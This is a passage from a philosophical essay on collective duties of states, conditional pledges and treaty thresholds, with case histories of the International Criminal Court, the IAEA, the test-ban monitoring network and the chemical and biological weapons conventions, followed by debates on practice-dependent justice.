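She calls the result a "normative gap". We want to hold someone responsible for the couple's injuries, but no individual tourist is responsible, and the tourists do not form a group agent that could be. The United Kingdom has no such gap, because even if John and his neighbours all have an excuse, the state could do better and is to blame for not doing so. Valentini thinks there may be such gaps in the Global Arena, where many powerful governments care little about global justice. A small government may reasonably expect its efforts to achieve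 almost nothing, although China or the United States could not reasonably expect this of theirs.

The comparison with Jack is not very close. Jack never has the chance to save a child, for reasons unrelated to his character. The tourists are sitting in front of a blocked cave, and each one's help would be useless only because of the others' attitudes, so each tourist's attitude gives the others an excuse for not helping.

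Schwenkenbecher reaches a harsher verdict on a similar case, in which bystanders watch one person beat another to death although two or more of them could have stopped the attacker. She holds that they had a joint duty to intervene and that each is individually guilty of failing to join in. This verdict may not apply to the tourists, because on her account people act jointly only if each believes that the others will contribute, and the tourists know that the others won't.

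Estlund's version of the problem involves two doctors and a patient. The patient will die painlessly unless Dr Slice cuts him open and Dr Patch stitches up the wound. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Each doctor is going to play golf whether or not the other turns up. Slice ought not to cut, since Patch won't be there to stitch, and Patch has no reason to come in, since there will be no wound. So both play golf and the patient dies, and it is hard to say what either doctor did wrong.

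Estlund sets out three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

- It is morally wrong if the patient is left to die.
- If something is morally wrong, some agent had an obligation to act differently.
- Neither doctor had an obligation to act differently.

A duty for each doctor to do her part if the other does would not help. Neither does her part, so neither breaks this duty.

Estlund's solution is to give up the second claim and say that the doctors broke a plural requirement, though neither broke an obligation of her own. It is a plural requirement that S does x and T does y if:

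- S's doing x would oblige T to do y,
- T's doing y would oblige S to do x, and
- it ought to be the case that S does x and T does y.

While both doctors are golfing, neither violates a conditional clause. Only the last clause implies that something has gone wrong, and a remark in Southwood's (2021) *The possibility of wildly unrealistic justice and the principle/proposal distinction* casts doubt on whether that is enough. Southwood is discussing another part of Estlund's theory, but he observes that claims about what ought to be the case are addressed to no one and make no demands. If this is true of Estlund's last clause, the plural requirement on the doctors amounts to an evaluative claim. It lets the patient's family say that his death was bad and that two people could have prevented it, which they could already say without the theory.

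Stemplowska denies that the doctors could have saved the patient. She compares them to the two people who must press matching buttons without communicating. Estlund answers that those two do not know which button to press, whereas Slice knows exactly where to cut and Patch knows how to stitch. A musician whose partner is not coming still knows how to play her half of a duet. This answer is convincing because the doctors have all the skill and knowledge they need and lack only the will.

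Mellor and Shea, in *What Are We to Do?*, think that the two doctors together ought to operate, although neither ought to do her part alone. They compare this use of "ought" to "outweigh", since Kim and Paul may together outweigh Mark when neither does alone. People can also have options together that none of them has alone. Suppose each of two rowers would stop rowing as soon as the other tried to move the boat forward. Neither can row it forward, but they would succeed if both intended to. Unlike a claim about what ought to be the case, Mellor and Shea's claim is supposed to guide action, by marking out the operation as the thing for the doctors to do. Blomberg and Petersson, in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, also accept obligations that several agents have only together. They require each agent to be able to see the situation from the group's perspective and to have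 at least a general capacity to think about what they ought to do together.

On these views, the family can accuse the doctors as a pair. But none of them gives Slice a reason to operate while Patch is playing golf. A government whose neighbours refuse to found an institution is in much the same position.

### Ten states and a threshold of seven

A hypothetical case shows what a single government may still have to do. Ten states could found an anti-poverty body, and each state's fair share is one unit of funding. The body would work best with all ten contributions but can open with seven. With fewer, it cannot open, and the states lose whatever they have paid. Only four states are willing to pay.

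If the four pay, they waste 4 and feed nobody. If one of the six also paid, the total would reach only 5, so its money would be wasted too. Valentini's argument implies that none of the ten has a duty to pay when everyone can foresee this.

Suppose that six states are willing. Any one of the other four could open the body by paying 1, so each of them has a duty to pay and breaks it by refusing. But if one of the six withdraws, a single extra payment is no longer enough, and those four states no longer have a duty to pay. Enoch mentions a similar oddity in a footnote. If my duty depends on others doing theirs, I may cause them to give up by announcing that I won't do mine, and my duty may then disappear. It would be strange if governments could escape their duties by announcing early enough that they intended to ignore them.

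A conditional pledge avoids most of this trouble. Each willing state signs a document that commits it to pay 1 once seven states have signed, and nothing before then. Treaties often have a similar clause, under which they take effect only after a set number of states ratify them. Suppose preparing and signing the pledge costs each state 0.01.

| States taking part | Waste if each pays at once | Waste if each signs the pledge |
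|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

The duty to pay lapsed because the money would achieve nothing. That is not a good reason to refuse to sign the pledge, since signing puts almost no money at risk. Valentini's exception for signalling supports the same conclusion, since she holds that agents should show their willingness to do a fair share unless even this is manifestly pointless. She treats signalling as part of the natural duty of justice, so the poor have standing to demand it. They can demand that a government state the terms on which it would pay and commit itself to them, though not that it pay for a body that will never open.

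Whether signing has any point depends on why the six states refuse. Perhaps three refuse only because they expect others to refuse, while the other three would refuse whatever happened. If the four willing states sign, the three that were waiting may follow, and the body would open with seven members. Watching who paid could not have revealed this, because neither group of refusing states pays. Estlund's and Valentini's cases exclude this possibility. Slice and Patch would each play golf even if the other came to the hospital, and the tourists all know that nobody is disposed to help. If Slice were staying away only because she expected Patch to do the same, a telephone call could save the patient.

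If it were certain that the six would never sign, the duty to sign would lapse too, as Björnsson's case of Kim and Jo suggests. But governments can rarely be certain of this, especially since a pledge can stay open for years. A foreign minister may be sure that her neighbours won't sign this year but not know what they will do after two more elections.

The pledge removes the risk of wasting money, but states may still be tempted to let others pay. Once seven states have signed, the other three get the benefits of the body for nothing, so each of the ten has some reason to hold back and hope that the rest will sign. Raising the threshold to ten would prevent this, but it would also let any single state block the body.

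States may also sign and then fail to pay. If each of seven signatories pays with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all seven will pay with probability of only about 0.7. If one defaults, the other six lose 6. They can protect themselves by paying into an account that returns the money unless all seven payments arrive by a certain date.

Suppose instead that the body costs exactly 7 however many of the ten states join, so each state's fair share is 0.7. If three states refuse, the other seven must each pay an extra 0.3 to cover the missing 2.1. On Valentini's account, justice requires each of the ten to offer 0.7, unless doing so is manifestly pointless. A state may also have a duty of beneficence to offer the extra 0.3, but the poor cannot insist on it. A hungry person may not care about the distinction, since the body cannot open without both amounts. It matters more to the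 seven states, which have a good case for recovering the 2.1 from those that refused.

Pledges also affect the duties of states that have not signed. In the original example, once six states have signed, any other state can open the body by adding its signature, so it can no longer say that its contribution would be pointless. If it refuses, it breaks an ordinary duty, and the poor know which government to blame. The four willing states cannot bring this about by themselves, but after they sign, only two more signatures are needed.

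## Enforcers that were created after the rules

Governments have several times created an enforcer for a rule that already existed, usually late and often with weaker powers than the first proposers wanted. Without such cases, the claim that people can build a missing agent would be hard to take seriously. The records of five attempts, one to punish genocide and four to control weapons, show who acted before there was an enforcer and how far the original rule shaped what they built.

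### The tribunal that did not exist in 1948

Lawyers had wanted an international criminal court for decades before the United Nations existed. William Schabas's *An Introduction to the International Criminal Court* traces the idea to a founder of the Red Cross, who proposed a court to try breaches of the Geneva Convention of 1864. In 1937 the League of Nations adopted a treaty to create an international criminal court, but too few states ratified it. The victors of the Second World War set up a tribunal at Nuremberg to try Nazi leaders. Its judges effectively confined crimes against humanity to acts committed after the war began in September 1939, which excluded earlier Nazi persecution. In response, Cuba, Panama and India asked the UN General Assembly to declare that genocide was a crime in peacetime too, and in December 1946 the Assembly ordered work on a genocide convention.

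An early draft included a model statute for a court, but delegates thought this too ambitious. By November 1948 the Assembly's legal committee had struck out even a mention of an international tribunal. In the minutes of 10 November (United Nations, 1948), the Egyptian delegate recalled that several delegations had voted for the deletion because no such court existed, which is the agency objection. He thought the deletion had left the convention very defective. The Belgian delegate said instead that governments had not wanted to commit themselves to accepting a tribunal they knew no details about. That worry is more reasonable, since a government can support having a court and still want to read its rules before submitting to it.

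The committee later put the tribunal back. Article VI of the Genocide Convention provides for trial by the courts of the state where the crime took place, or by "such international penal tribunal as may have jurisdiction" over states that have accepted it. This wording also dealt with the Belgian point, because signing the convention did not commit a state to a particular court.

Article VI is weaker evidence against the agency objection than it may seem. National courts already existed in 1948, so there were already institutions to carry out the duty to punish genocide. But governments have often committed genocide themselves or protected those who did, and victims in those countries had no court to turn to. For those cases, the drafters had written a rule about an enforcer that did not yet exist.

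The Assembly adopted the convention unanimously on 9 December 1948, and it entered into force in January 1951 after twenty ratifications. On the day of the vote, the Assembly asked the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, to study whether an international court was desirable and possible. The commission concluded that it was both.

According to a United Nations text of the time, the Assembly observed that it could decide only "on the basis of concrete proposals". Delegates proposed that a committee of seventeen states meet in Geneva in August 1951 to draft some. That committee and a successor produced drafts in 1951 and 1953. The Assembly then postponed the matter until states could agree on a definition of aggression, which they did in 1974.

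Work on the court resumed only in 1989, when Trinidad and Tobago revived the proposal, partly because it wanted help against drug traffickers. The Coalition for the ICC's *ICC history* also credits the end of the Cold War and the atrocities in Yugoslavia and Rwanda, for which the Security Council set up two temporary tribunals. The International Law Commission finished a draft statute in 1994. In the summer of 1998, delegates from 160 states met in Rome and adopted a revised statute by 120 votes to 7, with the United States voting against and 21 states abstaining.

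The Rome Statute needed 60 ratifications to take effect. Ten countries submitted theirs together on 11 April 2002, which brought the total to 66 and set the treaty to take effect on 1 July (Sadat 2002, *The International Criminal Court Treaty Enters Into Force*). Human Rights Watch (2002) noted that diplomats had expected this to take eight to ten years, but it took less than four. Meanwhile, a preparatory commission drafted the rules of procedure and detailed definitions of the crimes, so the judges who took office in 2003 did not have to begin by inventing their own procedure.

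The 1948 Genocide Convention shaped part of the law that later courts applied. In *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, a note for the UN's legal library, Schabas points out that the drafters' definition of genocide passed unchanged into the statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals and then into the Rome Statute. In September 1998 the Rwanda tribunal applied this definition when it convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, a former mayor, in the first conviction for genocide by an international court. The drafters had also voted to leave out most of what they called cultural genocide, and the later courts could not restore it.

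The convention had much less influence on how the court works, which draws more on Nuremberg and the two temporary tribunals. The state that revived the project had asked for a court with jurisdiction over drug trafficking, but the court does not have it.

As Southwood and Wiens argued, success alone does not prove that people had the ability to succeed. The record here provides further evidence of ability, because it shows that governments commissioned drafts, revised them and collected ratifications. But governments had also commissioned drafts in the early 1950s, and that effort failed. Part of the difference was the end of the Cold War, which no foreign ministry could have brought about for this purpose.

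### What the court cannot enforce

The International Criminal Court has no police, so it relies on governments to carry out its arrest warrants. In 2010 its judges added genocide to the charges against Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, but he continued to visit member states that did not arrest him. The court has not yet convicted anyone of genocide.

The International Criminal Court does better when a government cooperates. The Philippines left the court in 2019, during an investigation into killings in its anti-drug campaign, but the court kept jurisdiction over earlier crimes. In 2025 the Philippine authorities arrested Rodrigo Duterte, the former president who had taken the country out of the court, and handed him over, though his successor's government could have refused. Quell (2026), in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, reports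 that he was in custody in the Netherlands, with his trial due to open in November 2026.

The International Criminal Court claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on its members' territory, whatever the suspect's nationality. On that basis, it has issued warrants for the leaders of Russia and Israel, which are not members. The United States rejects this claim, and on 9 October 2026 it extended its sanctions from individual officials to the court itself. According to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026), the Treasury allowed transactions needed to keep the court running for another 180 days, to give member states time to address American concerns. The International Criminal Court's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) explains that member states moved their annual assembly from New York to The Hague because of the sanctions and visa restrictions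 on some attendees.

In September 2026 Quell counted 125 members, five of which had announced within a year that they would leave. Chad announced its departure four days after an American official asked it by telephone to reconsider its membership. Hungary announced in 2025 that it would leave, but after an election its parliament voted to stay. Those who wanted an enforcer seem to have work left after it is founded, because its members have to keep choosing to pay for it and obey it.

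### From the Baruch Plan to nuclear inspectors

The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. In Washington, a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had to work out what such controls would require. They reasoned that a plant that enriches uranium for power can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors watching rival national plants would always lag behind the governments running them. They proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous activities, such as uranium mining and enrichment, and leave the safer ones to nations. If a government seized one of the authority's plants, other countries would know at once and have time to react.

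Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN commission in June 1946. He added that punishment for violators must be certain and that no state should be able to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and it would not give up its veto. In December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

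In December 1953, President Eisenhower revived the idea of an agency in a much milder form. A small group of governments negotiated a statute, a conference adopted it in October 1956, and an eighteen-member preparatory commission made the practical arrangements. The International Atomic Energy Agency came into being in July 1957. It owned no mines or enrichment plants. Its main task was to spread the peaceful use of nuclear technology, and it could inspect only projects that it had helped with or that states had chosen to submit.

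The International Atomic Energy Agency's powers grew when governments wrote a new rule. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept the agency's inspections of all their nuclear material. The agency now mainly enforces this rule, but it existed before the treaty, so the negotiators could name a working enforcer in the text. The drafters of the Genocide Convention had been unable to do so.

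The inspections had a serious gap, which became clear in Iraq. Inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared under the treaty to check that its declarations were correct, but they had little means of finding out whether the declarations were complete. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights there, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at a site the agency had been visiting for years.

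The agency's board responded in 1992 by confirming that the agency could demand inspections at undeclared places. In 1997 the board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which states report more of their nuclear activities and open more places to inspectors. Each state has to agree to it separately, and most have. If a government breaks the rules, the board can report it to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2009.

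Part of the 1946 standard survived. The agency's job is still to check that peaceful nuclear work is not a cover for making bombs, which Acheson and Lilienthal's group thought inspection alone could not do reliably. International ownership and punishment without a veto, which were meant to make control reliable, did not survive. Iraq suggests that the group's doubts about inspection were reasonable. People who compare the agency with having no inspectors will probably call it a success, though those who wanted the full plan may call it a failure.

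### A monitoring network for a treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Scientists began preparing for its enforcement long before it was written. From 1976, a group of experts attached to the disarmament talks in Geneva worked out how countries could pool their earthquake records to detect underground explosions, and ran international trials of the method. When governments negotiated the treaty in the 1990s, they had a tested design to build on.

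They had more trouble agreeing on who must join. The treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors. Several governments insisted on a list that included India, Pakistan and Israel. India rejected this condition and had other objections, and the Geneva talks required consensus. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts how the negotiations ended without agreement in August 1996 and how the General Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote a month later. The vote allowed supporters to adopt the text without India's consent, but India and each of the other 43 states could still keep the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it.

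President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty for the United States on 24 September 1996 (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*), but the Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026 (CTBTO, *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*, 2026), but it is not one of the 44 states that must ratify before the treaty can enter into force. Nine of those ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and Russia have signed but have no ratification in place, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

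The states that signed set up a preparatory commission in November 1996, and it is still at work thirty years later. The commission, based in Vienna, runs a network of stations that monitor for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the atmosphere, and sample the air for radioactive particles. About 300 of the planned 337 stations and laboratories are in operation. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. The standard shaped this institution closely, since the ban determined what the network had to detect and the early trials showed how to detect it.

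But the commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. From a distance, a very small explosion may be hard to tell from an earthquake or a mining blast. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that President Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting secret tests, which both deny. IPPNW, a doctors' organisation that campaigns against nuclear weapons, maintains that all the signatories are complying. An on-site inspection might help to settle the matter.

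A funding shortage also threatened the monitoring, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026). The article described the shortage in August 2026, when the European Union again urged the remaining states to ratify.

No state except North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device since India and Pakistan did so in 1998. Realists, who expect little of a rule without penalties, have to explain this, and they can do so fairly well. The United States and Russia had carried out more than 1,700 tests between them and could study their weapons with computers instead, so they lost little by stopping. Late in 2025 both threatened to start again. Still, the monitoring network makes a sizable test much harder to hide, and a government may hold back because it expects others to find out, even if nobody can punish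 it.

### One weapons ban with inspectors and one without

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the suspected government may have a veto. In the late 1960s Britain had proposed that the UN Secretary-General should at least investigate alleged attacks, but the negotiators dropped the proposal.

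The Soviet Union helped to bring the convention into force in 1975 while expanding a vast secret weapons programme, which the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. This is the realist's best case. The agency objection did not apply, because the rule was clear and the Soviet government was able to follow it. The government broke the rule anyway, and there were no inspectors to detect the violation.

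From 1995 a group open to all members tried to repair the omission by negotiating a protocol with declarations, visits to laboratories and an organisation to carry them out. The chairman circulated a complete text in the spring of 2001. That July the United States rejected it, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. The group worked by consensus, and the talks collapsed. Governments had gone ahead without the United States in Rome three years earlier, but this time the other governments did not try to.

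They are now discussing the subject again. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a working group with seven topics, including compliance and verification. After its August session, the group had five negotiating days left to finish the recommendations it must give to a conference in 2027. Most of its progress had been on a mechanism for reviewing new science.

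The Chemical Weapons Convention and the biological convention have similarly worded bans, but only the chemical convention included an inspectorate from the beginning, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Both bans prohibit toxic or infectious agents except in types and quantities that a peaceful purpose justifies. In Article IX of the biological convention, members had promised to continue negotiating a chemical ban in good faith, but the article did not specify what institution would enforce it. The negotiations took another twenty years, and the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993.

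A preparatory commission in The Hague spent four years writing inspection manuals and training inspectors, who could start work soon after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997. By July 2023, the convention's members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, with inspectors present. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the inspections, has also had failures. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the weapons it declared, but the organisation's investigators later found that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons.

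Similar standards can lead to very different institutions, depending on how easily inspectors can check compliance and on who expects to lose from it. An army needs tonnes of chemical agents, which take up warehouses, whereas someone can grow a dangerous microbe from a small sample in equipment that vaccine makers also use. The chemical industry had helped governments test the inspections, while much of the American drug industry distrusted the biological protocol. The chemical talks also ended just after the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow had already agreed to destroy most of their stocks.

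### Thresholds in practice

A treaty with an entry-into-force clause binds no state until enough others have joined, like the conditional pledge of the ten hypothetical states. Negotiators choose how many states must join, and sometimes which ones.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Adopted or opened for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention | 20 | 1948 | 1951 |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency | 18, including three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States | 1956 | 1957 |
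| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 43, including the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States | 1968 | 1970 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 22, including the same three | 1972 | 1975 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 | 1993 | 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | 1996 | Not in force |
| Rome Statute | 60 | 1998 | 2002 |

Naming states does little harm if they already want the treaty, as the three powers named in 1968 and 1972 did. The test ban's negotiators named states that were openly hostile. Even with friendlier states a long list is risky. If each of 44 named states would ratify with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others, all of them would do so with a probability of

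0.98⁴⁴ ≈ 0.41.

By contrast, if each of 190 states independently had an even chance of ratifying, at least 60 would almost certainly do so. Real governments watch one another, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show how much depends on whether any one state can stop the others from going ahead.

A ratification threshold that any state can help to meet may also put pressure on hesitant states. Hungary supplied the 65th ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 1996, which meant the convention would take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States had joined. If the United States had stayed out, its chemical companies would have faced trade restrictions and its government would have had no part in setting up the inspectorate. It ratified four days before the deadline.

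However, the Rome Statute's threshold let the court open without the United States, Russia or China, and the court has had to work against the opposition of at least two of them. If the negotiators in Rome had required all three to ratify, the court would almost certainly not exist. The test ban's preparatory commission is a third possibility, which nobody planned. It does much of its job while its supporters wait for the last signatures.

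### Why these cases cannot give a success rate

Governments created the court, the atomic agency and the chemical inspectorate, they failed to create a biological one, and the test ban is somewhere in between. Counting these cases is not a reliable way to tell how often proposed enforcers get created, since they are well known largely because something came of them or because the failure was dramatic. Historians mention the League's court of 1937, for example, mainly because a later court exists. Nobody has a full list of the enforcers that were proposed and then forgotten.

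The result also depends on how one divides the cases and when one assesses them. The Baruch Plan and the atomic agency could count as one failure followed by one success, or as a single project that partly succeeded. Anyone who assessed the genocide tribunal in 1988 would have recorded forty years of failure, and anyone who assesses the court after the present sanctions have taken full effect may record a different result again.

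Even a random sample of five attempts would be too small to give a reliable success rate. If three of the five had succeeded, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 15 to about 95 per cent. The actual attempts were also not independent, since the end of the Cold War helped several of them. A government therefore cannot get the probabilities it would need for a new anti-poverty body, such as the 0.5 and 0.8 in the invented example, from this history. To estimate them, it would have to ask which states the body needs, what each of them stands to lose, and whether anyone could check that they were keeping their commitments.

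## Which standards can be set before an institution exists

Governments that accept a duty to found an anti-poverty body still have to decide what would make it fair. The body might give every country the same sum per hungry person, or give more where the local government is weak. It might refuse aid to a government that spends its own money on weapons, or feed that country's people anyway. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can settle such questions in advance, even if a capable agent were ready to act, because they think that what is fair within an institution depends on what kind of institution it is.

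### Fairness and the point of a practice

Hardly anyone denies that circumstances affect how best to carry out a principle. The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni grants this at the start of *Justice and the Priority of Politics to Morality* (2008), in a passage that Levy reproduces in *Onto the reading list* (2007). The laws that best serve justice in Corsica will differ from those that best serve it in Poland. Sangiovanni adds that existing institutions also help to justify first principles. According to his practice-dependence thesis, what justice requires, of whom and why, depends on how the practice in question is organised.

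Jubb (2016), in *Recover it from the facts as we know them*, explains the thesis through a dispute about camping. G. A. Cohen recommended socialism by describing a camping trip on which people help each other because someone needs help, without expecting anything back. Miriam Ronzoni, who accepts practice-dependence, replied that a camping trip is short and that everyone on it chose to come and enjoy a simple life together. Family members cannot leave so easily, their interests conflict for years, and they need some time, money and space that the others have no claim on. A rule that suits the trip could make family life suffocating.

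Sangiovanni's main example is the state. By obeying the law and supporting it, citizens provide one another with physical security and a stable system of property, without which they could hardly pursue any plans. He concludes that they owe one another an equal share in return, which they do not owe to foreigners. He still believes that all human beings matter equally, but he thinks equal concern requires different things in different relationships, just as reciprocity does in a football club and in a family.

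Aaron James reads Rawls in a similar way in *Constructing justice for existing practice* (2005). In his reading, Rawls starts from a practice that people already take part in, works out what it is for, and then asks which principles the participants could accept. De Bres describes how James later applied this approach to trade by examining countries' reliance on one another's markets, a practice that the World Trade Organization only partly administers. James takes complaints about unfair wages, prices and bargaining to be about how that whole practice treats its participants.

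The approach is plausible for an anti-poverty body too. If the body's purpose is mutual insurance, it may be fair to pay only countries that have contributed, but if its purpose is to relieve hunger, past contributions should not matter. Founders cannot know what would be fair until they have decided which purpose the body will serve.

An institution's founders can decide its purpose and write it into the charter. As Jubb notes, anyone can turn a principle that relies on facts about a practice into a conditional one. For example, if a body exists to relieve hunger, it should not favour past contributors. People can know this before such a body exists, just as Cohen and Ronzoni could argue about a hypothetical camping trip.

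A working institution may still turn out to have a different point from the one stated in its design. How serious this difficulty is depends on which kind of practice-dependence one accepts. In *Practice-Based Justice*, El Kholi (2013) distinguishes cultural conventionalism, which draws principles from the cultural practices that members of a community share, from institutionalism, which draws them from the structure and point of social and political institutions. A conventionalist could tell founders very little, since the new body has no members and so no shared customs, but an institutionalist could learn a good deal from a detailed draft.

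El Kholi also describes an objection to both forms: people may agree on how a practice works and still disagree about the values behind it. Americans' basic beliefs about their institutions might fit Michael Walzer's decentralised socialism as well as Robert Nozick's libertarianism. Walzer's answer is to check which interpretation the participants accept as an accurate account of what they do together. Founders can't do this because nobody participates yet. They can ask the governments that would pay and the people who would receive food, but their answers may change once the food arrives.

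### Atlantis

On the view that distributive justice depends on shared institutions, it would not require us to give anything to the people of Atlantis if the lost city reappeared, because they have never taken part in any institution or practice with us. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Philosophers who confine egalitarian justice to the state accept this conclusion, and so do many who extend it to the world economy. They could still think we should save the Atlanteans from starvation, and even Nagel would agree.

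People left out of existing institutions may have the most to gain from a new one. But if the Atlanteans have no claim to a share until they belong to an institution with us, that claim cannot be our reason for founding the institution.

Greetis rejects this view in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah, arguing that principles of distributive justice are supposed to determine who can take part in an economy, so existing membership cannot limit whom they cover. Coverage depends instead on the capacity to cooperate, which the Atlanteans have from the day we find them. This is a good answer to a government that bars Atlantis from trade and then says it owes Atlantis nothing because the two don't trade. It is less convincing when both sides would rather be left alone, since it seems odd that either should then owe the other part of its harvest.

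In *Fairness to Non Participants*, Reglitz defends theories on which people have an equal claim to some kind of share whether or not they belong to any practice. One is Hillel Steiner's left-libertarianism, on which everyone has an equal claim to the value of natural resources. The Atlanteans could then ask for part of the money other countries make from oil, which none of those countries created. But someone who thinks claims to a share depend on contributing to a common enterprise will reject Steiner's starting point.

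Arash Abizadeh's *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion* (2007) gives a reply that does not require a complete theory of shares. He distinguishes between institutions that must exist before claims of justice can arise and institutions that are needed only to satisfy such claims. A pension scheme is of the first kind, because nobody has a claim to a pension from a scheme that doesn't exist. A police force is of the second kind, because people without one still have a claim not to be robbed, and its absence is part of what is wrong with their situation. Anyone who wants to deny the Atlanteans' claims therefore has to show that justice needs institutions of the first kind, not just that it needs institutions.

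Barry and Valentini report that Abizadeh considers three readings of what Rawls called the basic structure of society: as social cooperation, as whatever has a pervasive impact on people's lives, and as coercion. He concludes that none of them plausibly confines egalitarian justice to a single state.

An anti-poverty body would probably face some claims that predate it and others that depend on its existence. If people have a right to food, they have it already, and the body is a means of honouring it. A member government's claim to an equal vote in the body's assembly would arise only once the assembly existed. But founders can decide beforehand that if there is an assembly, its members should have equal votes.

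### How existing practices can justify new ones

Critics also accuse practice-dependence of favouring the status quo. Barry and Valentini consider the view that people have claims to equality only if they cooperate under rules that they all recognise as binding and that serve their mutual advantage. On this view, a small elite that designed the rules for its own benefit and imposed them on everyone else would face no demand for equality, even though such systems produce some of the worst inequalities. Practice-dependence need not use such a strict test, but it raises the similar worry that principles derived from a practice may accommodate its faults.

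Jubb replies that practice-dependent theorists can still criticise the practices they study. Sangiovanni, for instance, holds that an institution cannot be just if it survives only by systematic coercion, because its terms must at least be justifiable to everyone who takes part. A practice may also contradict its own principles. The United States professed equality while its laws enforced a racial hierarchy, so critics could appeal to that professed equality against the laws. *Out of Practice* (2024), however, argues that practice-dependent theorists cannot explain where their critical standards come from as long as they treat justice as a limit on politics. It proposes treating justice as a purpose of politics instead.

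To justify an unbuilt institution, however, a theorist must do more than criticise existing ones. Ronzoni (2009), in *The Global Order as a Potential Case of Background Injustice*, tries to do this from within practice-dependence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, she asks whether we should create a global basic structure because of how states exercise power over one another. She denies that the central question is whether the world already has an unjust one. Jubb reports that she builds on Rawls's arguments about the basic structure and concludes that the lack of international regulation places excessive burdens on domestic political authorities.

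Tax competition illustrates the argument. In an invented case, two countries each tax company profits of 100 at 25 per cent and collect 25. One cuts its rate to 15 per cent, and profits of 80 move there from the other. It now collects 27, while its neighbour collects 5. The neighbour then cuts its rate to 15 per cent too and the profits move back, so each country collects 15. Neither has broken a rule, and both still have full legal control of their taxes, but they can no longer pay for the schools their citizens voted for. If the point of sovereignty is to let each people govern itself, the practice of sovereignty gives both countries a reason to found a body that limits such tax cuts.

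The same reasoning suggests a standard for the body before anyone has designed it. The body should protect each country's ability to choose its level of public spending, so a minimum tax rate would serve its purpose better than a uniform rate. De Bres makes the related point that governments can perhaps make the trading system fair by its own principles only if they link it to stronger labour and environmental regimes, or create new ones.

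So practice-dependence does not have to be conservative, but its scope is limited. Ronzoni's argument applies to states that already affect one another, and gives them no reason to found an institution for the Atlanteans. It also depends on a view of what sovereignty is for, since a government that thinks sovereignty means freedom to set any tax it likes will see nothing to correct in the example.

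### Predicting what an institution will do

Even founders who agree on what their institution is for may be unable to predict its effects. De Bres bases her missing content argument on this problem. She makes this argument alongside another, that no suitable agent exists to carry out principles for the whole global order. She holds that a principle guides action only if ordinary people can use it to get reasonably informative answers to the questions that arise where it applies. She argues that a principle for the whole global order cannot give such answers to people's many questions about justice in trade, immigration and climate policy, and so fails to guide action.

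De Bres's example is how countries join the World Trade Organization. Existing members have required some very poor applicants to accept lower tariffs, and to open more of their service industries, than the rules require of the members themselves. These terms look unfair, but to condemn them under a global difference principle, a critic has to show that they prevent the global order as a whole from having only those inequalities that benefit the worst-off most. Showing that the terms make some poor people poorer is not enough. De Bres thinks that nobody can trace the effects that far. Critics are then in a worse position than revolutionaries who disagree about how to overthrow a dictator, because the revolutionaries at least know what they want to achieve.

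The difficulty grows quickly with the number of rules. Ten rules form 45 pairs in which one rule might affect the other, and a hundred rules form 4,950, without counting the effects of three rules acting together. A single country is easier to study than the whole world. De Bres points out that Susan Moller Okin used Rawls's difference principle to criticise the traditional division of labour in American families, with evidence that others could test. Cohen doubted that even a national government could know enough to satisfy that principle, but de Bres replies that the problem is surely far worse for the whole world.

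She accepts that her argument may no longer hold if prediction methods improve. Her argument also concerns very large targets rather than unbuilt ones, and it supports a new body with a narrow task over a vague duty to reform everything. But even a small new body is hard to predict, because nobody has watched it work.

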